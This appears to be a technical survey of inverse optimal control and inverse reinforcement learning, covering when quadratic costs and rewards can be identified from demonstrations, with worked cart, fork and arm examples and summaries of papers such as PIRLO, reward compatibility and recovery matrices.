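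*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) proves that there are no other candidates if $R$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is invertible and the controls can steer the system to any state. In the paper's setting, random disturbances affect the system at every step and the agent minimises its average cost per step, but the Riccati equation is the same. The formula for the gain rearranges to $B^\top P(A-BK)=K$, and $A-BK$ is invertible, so the gain determines $B^\top P$. If two costs give the same gain, their matrices $P$ can therefore differ only by some $M$ with $B^\top M=0$, and subtracting one Riccati equation from the other gives the recipe above. The paper also constructs an estimator of the cost whose gain converges to the true gain as the amount of data grows, even though the cost remains ambiguous.

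Requiring $Q$ to be diagonal removes the ambiguity in the cart example, since $\mu$ appears off the diagonal. The researcher then always recovers $Q=I$, which is wrong if the agent's cost matrix was $Q'$.

Choosing the wrong cost matrix has only a small effect in this example. Suppose the velocity now moves the cart only half as far per step, so that the top-right entry of $A$ falls from 1 to 0.5. The best gain is then $(0.50,\ 1.00)$ for $Q$ and $(0.52,\ 0.99)$ for $Q'$. This is a much milder failure than in the two-state world, where the shaped reward led the agent to the wrong state. Here, keeping the cost quadratic and $Q'$ positive semidefinite prevents the potential from becoming large.

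### What a deadline adds

The argument for $Q'$ relied on the potential going to zero as the system came to rest. If the task instead stops after a fixed number of steps $N$, a term $-x_N^\top Mx_N$ remains, and the agent can influence it. An optimal controller's gain also changes as the final step approaches. The table shows the gains for the cart, calculated using the Riccati equation with no cost on the final state.

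| Actions left, including this one | Gain for $Q=I$ | Gain for $Q'$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.500) | (−0.333, 0) |
| 3 | (0.286, 1.000) | (0, 0.500) |
| 4 | (0.400, 1.200) | (0.348, 1.087) |
| 5 | (0.420, 1.238) | (0.418, 1.230) |
| 6 | (0.422, 1.243) | (0.422, 1.243) |
| Unlimited | (0.422, 1.244) | (0.422, 1.244) |

With two actions left, an agent with $Q=I$ brakes, while an agent with $Q'$ pushes the cart away from the target. An observer can therefore tell which of the two costs the agent has if the recording includes the end of the task.

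*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) proves that the gains determine $Q$ uniquely if the horizon has at least $n+2$ time points, which for the cart means three actions. The proof assumes that $R$ is the identity, that the final state has no cost, that $A$ is invertible, that no control is redundant and that the controls can steer the system anywhere. It works backwards from the deadline. Let $\Delta Q$ be the difference between two costs that give the same gains, and $\Delta P$ the difference between their matrices $P$. As before, $B^\top\Delta P$ must be zero, now at every time step. One step before the end, $\Delta P=\Delta Q$, so $B^\top\Delta Q=0$. A step earlier, $\Delta P=\Delta Q+A^\top\Delta QA$, which gives $B^\top A^\top\Delta Q=0$. Each further step back gives the same condition with one more factor of $A^\top$. Because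 the controls can steer the system anywhere, these conditions together force $\Delta Q$ to be zero.

A researcher who has trajectories instead of the gains also needs the trajectories to be varied enough. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, it is sufficient that the recorded actions give linear equations that determine all $n(n+1)/2$ entries of $Q$. These equations leave out the last action of each trajectory, which is always zero.

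A deadline helps only if the researcher knows something about the terminal cost, the penalty on the final state. An agent with $Q'$ and terminal cost $x_N^\top Mx_N$ behaves exactly like an agent with $Q$ and no terminal cost, because the terminal cost cancels the leftover term. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) proves the equivalent result for continuous-time systems with fewer controls than states. To remove the ambiguity, the paper assumes that the terminal cost is a known multiple of $Q$.

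### If the cost of effort is unknown

Most results of this kind assume that $R$ is the identity. With one control this only sets the scale, but with several it also assumes how the agent weighs the controls against each other. Suppose one controller runs two unrelated machines, each with its own state, control and cost. Multiplying all the weights for the first machine by ten leaves the best control of both machines unchanged, since neither affects the other. No recording of the machines can therefore reveal the relative weight the controller gives them, with or without a deadline.

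Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, work out what else the researcher needs to know to recover $R$. They consider continuous motion over a finite horizon and assume the gain $K(t)$ is known at every moment. If the researcher also knows $Q$ and the terminal cost, $R$ is unique exactly when the rows of $K(t)$ are linearly independent over the whole horizon. Each row gives one control's response to the state, so the condition fails if some fixed combination of the controls is always zero, because the agent's behavior then never reveals the cost of using that combination. The condition also fails if two controls have identical effects.

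If the researcher knows only the terminal cost, the final moment can be enough to determine $R$, because $P$ equals the terminal cost matrix at that moment and the gain formula links it directly to $R$. Cao and colleagues prove that $R$ is unique if the terminal cost matrix is positive definite and no control is redundant. If the researcher knows $R$ instead, $Q$ and the terminal cost each determine the other, provided that the controls can steer the system anywhere.

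### Controllers that keep replanning

Many practical controllers use receding-horizon control, which means they plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action, and then plan again from the new state. Each new plan moves the deadline one step later, so the agent never reaches it. An observer sees only first actions, all chosen with the same number of steps left to plan, so the recording never shows the informative changes in gain near the deadline.

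*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) limits how many cost weights can be identified from first actions. The cost may include linear terms as well as quadratic ones, for example because the agent's target is not at zero. The first action is then a fixed linear function of the state plus a constant. With $n$ states and $m$ controls, this function has $m(n+1)$ coefficients, or $mn$ if the cost has no linear terms. A cost with $p$ unknown weights cannot be unique if $p$ exceeds the number of coefficients. It also cannot be unique if $p$ exceeds $m$ times the number of observed actions, because each observation supplies only $m$ numbers.

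The counterexample has one state, one control and three unknown weights. The agent's control is a straight-line function of the state, and the line's slope and intercept cannot determine all three weights. Observing the agent at two different states fixes the line, so further observations add nothing. The cart has the same problem if its cost has no linear terms, since a general symmetric $Q$ has three separate entries and the agent's rule supplies only $mn=2$ numbers. A diagonal $Q$ has only two unknown entries, so it meets this counting condition, but the condition is necessary rather than sufficient. Linear terms can make a cost easier to identify, because the constant in the agent's rule gives extra information. But if the researcher knows $Q$ and $R$ and is missing only the linear weights on both state and control, no amount of data determines them all, because there are $n+m$ weights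 and the constant has only $m$ entries.

Jin and colleagues also simulated a system like the cart, and their results show how much this ambiguity affects predictions in one case of transfer. They observed eight actions of an agent that planned ten steps ahead. They knew $R$ but had to infer all three entries of $Q$, one more than the behaviour can determine. They then used the inferred cost to predict what the agent would do at 1,000 new states if it planned only four steps ahead, or only two. The mean errors were 0.16 for four steps and 0.38 for two, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for copying the feedback rule. Noise does not explain the remaining errors, because the observations were exact. The inexact cost still predicted the agent's actions much better than the copied policy did, although only the planning horizon changed and the dynamics stayed the same.

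### Identifiable, but hard to recover

Uniqueness theorems assume exact data. In the table of gains for the cart, the two costs produce clearly different gains over the last few actions, but with six actions left the gains agree to three decimal places. If the recording stops before the last five actions, a researcher would have to measure the gain to within about 0.0005 to tell the costs apart. The cost is still formally unique, but the problem is badly conditioned.

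Yu and colleagues measure how badly conditioned a problem is by how nearly a different cost would fit. Their index is the smallest amount by which any change of a given size in the cost weights violates the conditions for the observed behaviour to be optimal. If the index is zero, some change in the weights would leave the observed behaviour optimal. If it is small but positive, the cost is unique, but the bound on the error in the recovered weights grows roughly as one over the index. Two further indices measure how varied the recorded states are and how much the gain changes during the task. These matter because Yu and colleagues infer $A$ and $B$ from the same recordings.

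They tested these indices on a simulated system with four states and two controls, adding about 3 per cent noise to the measurements. With 16 demonstrations of a complete two-second task, the median error in the recovered weights was about 10 per cent of their overall size. In a deliberately poor experiment, they used eight demonstrations that started closer to rest and recorded only the first 0.2 seconds of a four-second task. The index for the cost was zero to the reported precision, the typical error in the weights rose to about 32 per cent, and the trajectories predicted from the recovered model bore almost no relation to the real ones.

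That experiment changed several things at once and ruined the estimates of $A$ and $B$. Yu and colleagues ran another test in which they used the full two seconds to estimate the dynamics but only the first 3 per cent of the task to infer the cost. The estimated dynamics remained accurate, while the recovered cost and the predicted trajectories became much worse. This fits the cart's gains, where the information about the cost comes mostly from the end.

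Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind reduces the error in the weights only slowly. On a model of two masses connected by springs, going from 30 demonstrations to 1,000 roughly halved the error.

Researchers who study human movement face the same difficulty with another kind of cost. They often assume that people minimise a weighted sum of known quantities, such as joint torque or hand speed, and try to recover the weights. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) simulated a two-joint arm reaching for a target, using a cost with five such terms. They added noise of 0.1° to 10° to each joint angle, then searched for the weights whose optimal movement came closest to the noisy one. They recovered the weights well at most noise levels, but at a few the weights were clearly wrong even though the predicted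 movement matched the true one.

Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated terms, such as joint velocity and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Shifting weight from one to the other barely alters the best movement, so the noise determines how the fit divides the weight between them. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that people care about smoothness more than speed. Each fit used a single movement, and Bečanović and colleagues expect more examples to help.

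The choice of fitting method also matters. A popular and faster alternative computes no predicted movement and instead looks for the weights under which the recorded movement comes closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for optimality. According to Bečanović and colleagues, earlier work on a similar arm found that this method produced large errors in both weights and movements with only 0.1° of noise. One likely reason is that the conditions involve velocities and accelerations, which magnify measurement errors. If samples are 0.01 seconds apart, as in their simulation, independent errors of 0.1° in the angle become errors of about 14° per second in the velocity, and the method fits the weights as if the person had intended these errors.

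## What do demonstrations leave open about states the demonstrator never visits?

Suppose a demonstrator comes to a fork. Going left earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Going right earns no immediate reward and leads to a room, where the demonstrator can either collect a reward of $x$ or leave with 0, and the task ends either way. The discount factor is 0.9, and the demonstrator is exactly optimal. The researcher knows everything except $x$, and sees the demonstrator go left every time.

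Going right is worth 0.9 times the larger of $x$ and 0. The demonstrator went left, so $0.9\max(x,0)\le1$, which means $x\le1.11$. If the room were any better than that, the demonstrator would have gone there. This upper limit rises with distance, to 8.2 if the room is 20 steps from the fork and 194 if it is 50 steps away. There is no lower limit at any distance, because the demonstrator would go left whether the room contained a small prize with $x=1$ or a trap with $x=-10$.

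Knowing what the demonstrator would do inside the room would reveal the sign of $x$, since a demonstrator would collect only if $x\ge0$ and leave only if $x\le0$. Without this knowledge, a learned reward can fail even in an unchanged environment if an agent starts in the room. If the researcher has settled on $x=1$ and the true value is $-10$, the agent collects and loses 10.

### Two definitions of the feasible set

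Metelli and colleagues gave the feasible reward set its explicit definition in 2021. As *Offline Inverse RL* restates it, a reward belongs to the set if the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ is optimal in every state:

$$\overline{\mathcal R}_\pi=\{\,r:\;Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\ge Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } a\,\}$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. This definition requires knowing what the demonstrator would do in the room, which the demonstrations do not show.

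*Offline Inverse RL* replaces it with a weaker condition. Let $J^{\pi}(r)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from the task's usual starting states. The new set is

$$\mathcal R_\pi=\{\,r:\;J^{\pi}(r)=\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)\,\}$$

A reward now belongs to the set if, under that reward, the demonstrator could not have done better from where it started. Equivalently, the demonstrated action must be optimal in every state the demonstrator visits, assuming the best possible behaviour everywhere else.

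A policy that is optimal in every state is also optimal from the starting states, so the new set contains the old one. In the fork example, the old set is $x\le0$ if the demonstrator would leave the room, and $0\le x\le1.11$ if it would collect. The new set is $x\le1.11$, the union of the two. *Offline Inverse RL* proves that, in general, the new set is the union of the old sets for all policies that agree with the demonstrator in the states it visits. With ten such rooms off the demonstrator's path, each offering two actions, the new set is the union of 1,024 old sets, one for each combination of choices the researcher did not see.

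The wider set does no additional harm when the agent imitates the demonstrator in the same environment from the same start, because an agent trained with $x=1$ or $x=-10$ goes left and never enters the room. The extra candidates matter when the agent starts somewhere else or when a change to the environment blocks the left-hand path.

### When the researcher does not know where other actions lead

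So far we have assumed the researcher knows that the right-hand path leads to the room. In practice, the researcher often has to learn the transition probabilities from data too. A fixed dataset contains no information about the effects of actions that nobody in it took.

Suppose nobody in the data has gone right, so the path could lead either to the room or straight out of the task with nothing. If it leads to the room, the feasible set is $x\le1.11$. If it leads straight out, any $x$ fits, because the agent can never collect it. Both worlds produce the same data, so an algorithm that estimates the feasible set will behave the same way in both. The two sets are far apart, so no estimate can be close to both, and in at least one of the worlds the algorithm will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it receives.

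*Offline Inverse RL* proves this argument formally. The new feasible set is not learnable from a fixed dataset that omits a state an agent could reach, even if the researcher already knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. The only obstacle is therefore the missing transitions. Omitting states that no policy can reach doesn't matter, because their rewards have no effect.

The researcher can learn two sets, one inside the feasible set and one containing it. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every transition model that agrees with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one such model. In the example, the inner set is $x\le1.11$ and the outer set contains every $x$. If the right-hand path leads to the room with probability one half, for instance, the feasible set is $x\le2.22$. The paper proves that no learnable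 set inside the feasible set is larger than the inner set, and no learnable set containing the feasible set is smaller than the outer set.

The older definition does much worse when the researcher constructs an inner set for it. The researcher doesn't know what the demonstrator would do in the room, so a reward is certain to fit only if both collecting and leaving are optimal there, which leaves $x=0$. Similarly, if the data miss at least one state at every step of a task, then at each step after the first, all demonstrated actions and all actions in states outside the data must earn the same amount, and other actions in the visited states can earn no more than that. These rewards contain almost no information about what the demonstrator wants.

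### Testing a reward with PIRLO

*Offline Inverse RL* proposes an algorithm called PIRLO (Pessimistic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) to estimate the inner and outer sets. PIRLO needs one dataset from the demonstrator and another from a behavioural policy. The behavioural policy can be any policy in the same environment that sometimes takes the demonstrator's action in every state the demonstrator visits. The task has a fixed number of steps.

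PIRLO first lists the states that the demonstrator visited at each step and the action it took there. It then uses the second dataset to count where each action led, which gives an estimate of each transition probability and a margin of error. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the action was taken in that state. If the data contain no examples of an action in a state, PIRLO allows any transition. This produces a set of plausible transition models that includes the true one with high probability.

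The researcher then supplies a candidate reward. For every visited state, PIRLO computes the highest and lowest Q-value each action could have under any plausible model, assuming the best behaviour in the unvisited states. The candidate enters the inner set if the lowest value of the demonstrated action is at least the highest value of every alternative. It stays in the outer set if the highest value of the demonstrated action is at least the lowest value of every alternative.

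Suppose the second dataset does contain people who went right at the fork, and it puts the chance of reaching the room between 0.5 and 0.7. PIRLO then accepts values of $x$ up to 1.59, which fit under every plausible model, and rejects values above 2.22, which fit under none. It leaves the values in between undecided.

The two Q-values in each comparison may come from different transition models, even though only one model can be true. This makes the inner set somewhat smaller and the outer set somewhat larger than necessary, but it makes the test fast and preserves the guarantee that, with high probability, every reward in the estimated inner set is feasible and every feasible reward is in the estimated outer set. A simpler algorithm in the same paper, which treats the estimated transition probabilities as exact, has no such guarantee with finite data. PIRLO may need a lot of data for its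 guarantee, since the paper's upper bound on the amount contains a term that grows with the sixth power of the number of steps.

The "pessimism" in PIRLO's name concerns which rewards to accept. Other methods apply pessimism to the reward itself by assigning low values to whatever the data do not cover. PIRLO does not do this, and if several candidate rewards pass the test, it does not select one or specify how to act.

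### What the demonstrator's own data can certify

Many applications have only the demonstrator's data. *Offline Inverse RL* proves a discouraging result for this case when the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. In every state the demonstrator visits, every reward in the inner set gives the demonstrated action at least as much immediate reward as any other action.

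The proof compares the demonstrated action $a^*$ with some other action $a$ in the same state. For $a^*$ to be optimal, the rewards must satisfy

$$r(s,a)\;\le\; r(s,a^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a^*]-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

The data show where $a^*$ leads but not where $a$ does, so the inner set requires the inequality to hold wherever $a$ might lead, including the best state. In that case the last term is at least as large as the one before it, so together they are zero or negative, and $r(s,a)$ can't exceed $r(s,a^*)$.

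This rules out certifying any reward under which the demonstrator gives something up now to gain more later. The driver in the first section prefers the coast road, with a reward of −5, to the motorway, with a reward of −2, because the motorway leads to congestion. If the driver is exactly optimal and always takes the coast road, a researcher with only this driver's records doesn't know about the congestion. If the motorway led to the same quiet junction as the coast road, it would be worth $-2+0.9(-6)=-7.4$, against −10.4 for the coast road, and the driver's choice would be a mistake. The driver's true reward is therefore missing from the inner set, although it remains in the outer one.

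The inner set contains the reward that gives 0 for every demonstrated action and −1 for every other action. Learning that reward is little different from copying the behaviour, and it has the same weakness when the environment changes.

Information about the roads helps, but more recordings of the same driver do not. If the researcher knows where one alternative action leads, and its possible destinations or their probabilities differ from those of the demonstrated action, the inner set includes some reward functions that give the alternative a higher immediate reward. This information is about the environment, so it can come from a map or from other drivers with quite different goals.

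PIRLO's one test on real behaviour shows how much a modest amount of such information helps. Ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway, and their task was to change lanes to drive safely and quickly. The researchers reduced each situation to one of 80 states, defined by which directions were free, whether the car was changing lane, and its speed. They pooled all ten drivers' records to estimate the transitions, then tested three rewards against each driver separately.

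| Reward tested | Accepted | No verdict | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive for the driver's own actions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative for a blocked right lane, a car ahead or a lane change | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The previous reward with its sign reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PIRLO usefully rejected the absurd reward for every driver. But it certified only the reward that restates each driver's behaviour, and only after the researchers removed some records in which the two datasets conflicted. It rejected the plausible reward for four drivers and reached no verdict for the rest. Those four rejections are hard to interpret because the drivers may have wanted something else, but the reduction to 80 states also made drivers look more random than the theory assumes.

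### Rewards that nearly fit

A feasible set treats every reward outside it as equally wrong. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace this with a measure of how badly a reward fits. For a candidate reward $r$ and the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, it is

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)-J^{\pi}(r)$$

The loss of a candidate reward $r$ is how much the demonstrator would be losing if $r$ were its real reward. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with zero loss. In the paper's example, someone who could have a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to both the muffin and the soup. Both are infeasible because the cake would have been better, but the first has a loss of only 0.01 and the second a loss of 1.

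The main reason for the change is that the feasible set cannot be learned efficiently in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this holds even if rewards and transitions are linear functions of a few known features, which is the usual assumption for handling large state spaces. Their example is a one-step problem with two actions. In every state, the first action earns the same unknown amount $\theta$, between −1 and 1, and the second earns 0. If the demonstrator takes the first action in every state, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, $\theta$ must be 0. The researcher therefore has to check the demonstrator's action in every state, even though only one number is unknown.

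With a million equally likely starting states, that single exception gives $\theta=1$ a loss of one millionth under the new measure, so overlooking it is a negligible error.

To estimate the loss, their algorithm first explores the environment and records where actions lead. To test a candidate reward, it uses these records to estimate the most that any policy could collect under that reward, then subtracts the demonstrations' average. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. If the features make the problem linear, the exploration needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With a fixed dataset, however, the researcher can't explore, so unseen transitions are a problem again. Lazzati and colleagues develop versions of the measure that allow for this, but only for problems small enough to list every state.

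A graded measure does not reduce the ambiguity about unvisited states. At the fork, the loss is zero for both $x=1$ and $x=-10$, and it is positive only when $x$ exceeds 1.11. Accepting small losses enlarges the set of candidates. For example, a threshold of 0.08 also admits $x=1.2$.

The measure also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every number in the second muffin reward by 100 reduces its loss from 1 to 0.01, the same as the first reward's, although it still ranks the muffin equal to the soup and below the cake. A reward of zero everywhere has no loss. The threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher fixes the scale of the candidates in advance.

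### Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes

A softmax demonstrator would sometimes go right at the fork, and how often it does so is evidence about $x$. With $\sigma=1$, it goes right in about 27 per cent of runs if $x=-10$ and in about 55 per cent if $x=1$. Its choices inside the room provide further evidence about $x$.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers softmax demonstrators in tasks with a fixed number of steps. It proves that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus changes to the reward on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator. The earlier results on potential shaping assumed finitely many states and actions, but this result also covers continuous states and actions.

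Events with probability zero are rarer than they sound. With finitely many actions, a softmax agent eventually reaches every state it can reach, so entering the room does not have probability zero. Continuous actions allow more of these events, but they are mostly harmless. For example, any single exact steering angle has probability zero, so its reward can be anything without affecting the behaviour.

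The theorem does not apply to an exactly optimal demonstrator. That demonstrator enters the room with probability zero, but the researcher still can't change the reward there freely, because with $x=10$ the demonstrator would turn right. For softmax agents, the same events have probability zero under every reward, so changing the reward can't make them happen.

So unlimited data from a softmax demonstrator would determine $x$ in the fork example, since the researcher knows the other rewards and potential shaping would alter them. The data needed depends on how often the demonstrator errs. With $\sigma=0.05$, a demonstrator with $x=1$ still goes right in about 12 per cent of runs, so a researcher would soon notice a prize of that size. Mild and severe traps are much harder to tell apart. Whether $x$ is −1 or −10, the demonstrator enters the room about twice in a billion runs, and once inside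 it almost always leaves. It would enter and collect in about four runs out of a billion billion with $x=-1$, and far less often with $x=-10$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error in a learned reward that is linear in known features, without assuming that the demonstrator covers every state. Their bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. But the error measure weights each mistake in the reward by how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour responds to it, so mistaking a trap with reward −10 for one with reward −1 adds almost nothing to the measured error. The bound also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, and that minimum grows as the least visible part of the reward has less effect on behaviour.

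## Can a cost be recovered when parts of the trajectory are missing?

A researcher can infer more about the cost when the recording has a gap than when the demonstrator never visits a state. If the cost has a simple enough form, a short piece of a trajectory can determine it completely.

The usual assumption is that the cost is a weighted sum of known features:

$$c(x,u)=\omega_1\phi_1(x,u)+\dots+\omega_p\phi_p(x,u)$$

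A feature is a quantity such as the squared distance from a target or the squared torque at a joint. The researcher knows the features and the dynamics $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, and wants to find the weights $\omega$ up to a common scale factor.

### What a few steps reveal

Suppose the recording contains only a few steps from the middle of a task. The agent chose those actions partly for their effect on costs incurred after the recording stops. To account for that effect, the researcher only needs to know how much the remaining cost would change if the state $x_t$ were slightly different. This is the costate $\lambda_t$, the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to $x_t$, which has one entry for each of the $n$ state variables.

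On an optimal trajectory, no small change to an action can lower the total cost. Changing $u_t$ alters the cost of this step, and it also alters the next state and therefore the cost of everything afterwards. These two effects must cancel:

$$\Big(\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial u_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\omega+\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1}=0$$

A change to $x_t$ also affects both this step's cost and the next state, which links each costate to the next one:

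$$\lambda_t=\Big(\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\omega+\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1}$$

The researcher can calculate all the derivatives from the recorded states and actions. Only the weights and the costates are unknown, and both equations are linear in them.

Suppose we record two steps of the one-state controller from the section on quadratic costs, where the control adds to the state and the cost per step is $qx^2+ru^2$. At $x=8$ the agent chooses $u=-4$, and at $x=4$ it chooses $u=-2$. The first equation gives $\lambda_1=8r$ for the first action and $\lambda_2=4r$ for the second. The second equation, applied at $x=4$, gives $\lambda_1=8q+\lambda_2$. So $8r=8q+4r$, or $r=2q$, which is the correct ratio even if the agent has hundreds of steps left. A single step would not be enough, because $\lambda_1=8r$ does not involve $q$.

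If the researcher wrongly assumed that the task ended after the second step, $\lambda_2$ would be zero, and the equations' only solution would be $q=r=0$. The closest fit with weights that sum to one would put less weight on effort than on distance, although the true weight on effort is twice as large.

### The recovery matrix

After eliminating $\lambda_1$, the example becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}8&-8&1\\0&-4&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}q\\r\\\lambda_2\end{bmatrix}=0$$

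*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) calls the matrix on the left the recovery matrix. For a recording of $l$ steps with $m$ controls, it has $ml$ rows. It has $p+n$ columns, one for each of the $p$ weights and one for each of the $n$ entries of the last costate.

The rank of the matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. If the list of features is complete, the true weights and costate solve these equations, so the rank is at most $p+n-1$. If the rank reaches that number, every solution is a multiple of the true one, and the researcher has recovered the weights. If it is lower, other weights fit the recording too. If the rank is $p+n$, the only solution is zero, which suggests that a feature is missing from the list.

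Adding a step where the matrix $\partial f/\partial x$ is invertible cannot lower the rank, but it may not raise it. For the cart with all of $Q$ unknown, both $Q$ and $Q'$ solve the equations of every recording that stops before the deadline, because the unknown costate can offset the difference between them. Similarly, a long list of candidate features is more likely to include the right ones, but two different combinations may then explain the same trajectory, and no recording of that trajectory can distinguish them.

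To find the shortest sufficient recording, Jin and colleagues start with one step and add more, one at a time, until the rank reaches $p+n-1$. Each step adds $m$ rows, so this takes at least $(p+n-1)/m$ steps. The rank doesn't work as a test with noisy data, because small errors make almost any matrix full rank. The algorithm instead compares the two smallest singular values, which measure how far the best solution and the next independent one are from satisfying the equations. It stops when the second-smallest is, for example, 100 times the smallest.

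In a simulated regulator with two states, one control and three unknown weights, the equations recovered the weights from about 20 of the task's 100 steps, wherever the recording began. Counting rows gives a minimum of four steps. Older methods use the same optimality conditions but treat the last recorded step as the end of the task. They needed about 25 steps if the recording began at step 1 and about 60 if it began at step 3. From later starting points, they gave wrong weights until the recording reached the real end. One of those weights was negative, so the inferred cost fell as that state moved away from zero.

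The second test used a one-second movement of a simulated two-joint arm, sampled 2,000 times. The true cost function was 0.6 times the squared torque at one joint plus 0.4 times the squared torque at the other. For some runs, Jin and colleagues added the cubes and fourth powers of the torques as irrelevant candidate terms.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Candidate features | Average steps needed | Average relative error in the weights |
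|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00001 | 2 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 289 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 244 | 0.0022 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 414 | 0.0032 |

More noise did not increase the error, because the algorithm used more data before stopping. Even with four irrelevant features, it needed only about a fifth of the movement. However, the noise was mild, at 0.001 radians (about 0.06°) in the joint angles. Bečanović and colleagues report that a method based on the same conditions produced large errors on a similar arm with 0.1° of noise.

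### Joining separate segments

A recording may consist of several segments, none long enough to recover the cost on its own. *Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control* (Liang, Jin and Mou, 2020) combines them by eliminating the costate from each segment. In the one-state example, subtracting the second row from the first leaves $8q-4r=0$, an equation in the weights alone. The researcher can stack such equations from any number of segments, whatever happened between them, as long as the agent had the same cost throughout.

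Each segment has its own unknown future, so $n$ of its $ml$ equations are needed to find its costate. At most $ml-n$ remain to constrain the weights. For a two-joint arm with four states and two controls, two steps give four equations, and finding the four costate entries uses all of them, leaving none to constrain the weights. Longer segments can also add no information about the weights. Near the target, the states and actions are close to zero, so the terms that the weights multiply are almost zero too. In the one-state example, any later pair of steps gives $r=2q$ again.

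Liang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with five features, whose true weights were 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Steps 1 to 4 alone gave at most four equations in the weights. Four independent equations would have been enough, but only three were independent, and the estimated weight on the second joint's angle was 325 instead of 1. Adding steps 10 to 13 recovered all five weights. Most segments were usable, except those very near the end, such as segments within the last ten of the 100 steps. These trajectories had no added noise, and Liang and colleagues leave noisy data to future work.

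### Learning from a few keyframes

Sometimes the researcher has only isolated points, with no actions and no consecutive states. For example, someone teaching a robot might specify a few keyframes, which are positions the robot should pass through at roughly specified times. The equations above do not apply directly, because calculating their derivatives requires the actions and the full states.

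Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, instead guess the weights, compute the robot's best trajectory under them, and measure how far it passes from each keyframe. They then differentiate the optimality conditions to find how the trajectory changes with the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the distance. A person may ask for a movement faster than the robot's motors allow, so the method also learns a time-warping function that converts the demonstrator's time $\tau$ into the robot's time $t$, in the simplest case $t=\beta\tau$.

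More costs fit a set of keyframes than fit a full trajectory, because the path between keyframes and the actions along it can vary. If the timing is also unknown, still more costs fit. Suppose someone wants the one-state controller to start at distance 8, reach 2 at time 1 and reach 0.5 at time 2. A controller that halves the distance at every step does this if one unit of the person's time equals two steps, and a controller that removes three quarters of the distance at every step does it if one unit equals one step. The first controller's cost weights effort twice as heavily as distance, while the second's weights distance 2.25 times as heavily as effort. More keyframes on the same curve would not distinguish the two costs, but a single keyframe would if the timing were known.

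Jin and colleagues derive a minimum number of keyframes by counting. If each keyframe gives $o$ numbers, and there are $p$ unknown weights and $s$ timing parameters, $N$ keyframes can determine them all only if $oN\ge p+s$. Their test on a two-joint arm had four unknown weights and one timing parameter, and each keyframe gave two joint angles, so the minimum was three keyframes. With three, the trajectory fitted but the parameters were wrong, and the method recovered them only in the tests with four or eight.

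The wrong weights had little effect on where the arm finished in that test. From a new starting position, it finished 0.0060 from the goal with weights learned from one keyframe, compared with 0.0035 with the true weights. The features contained the goal, so almost any sensible weights would have brought the arm close to it. When Jin and colleagues replaced the features with a small neural network that did not contain the goal, the arm finished 1.4 from the goal after learning from five keyframes near the start. Placing one of the five at the goal reduced this distance to 0.45.

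They also taught a simulated drone to fly through two gates using five positions. One version of the cost had a weight for the squared distance to each of the four gate posts. The best fit made every post attractive, so the learned cost rewarded the drone for being close to the obstacles. Requiring the posts to repel the drone made the fitting error more than eight times larger. The attractive version still guided the drone well from two new starting positions with the gates in the same places.

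### Averaging over hidden stretches

The methods so far assume an exactly optimal agent. If the agent's behaviour is random, a researcher can instead ask how probable each way of filling in a hidden stretch is. In the maximum-entropy approach to whole trajectories, the probability of a trajectory $X$ is roughly proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\Phi(X))$, where $\Phi(X)$ contains the total of each feature along the trajectory and $\theta$ the reward weights. Researchers usually fit the weights by adjusting them until the model's expected totals match the demonstrated ones. If part of the trajectory is hidden, they cannot calculate the demonstrated totals.

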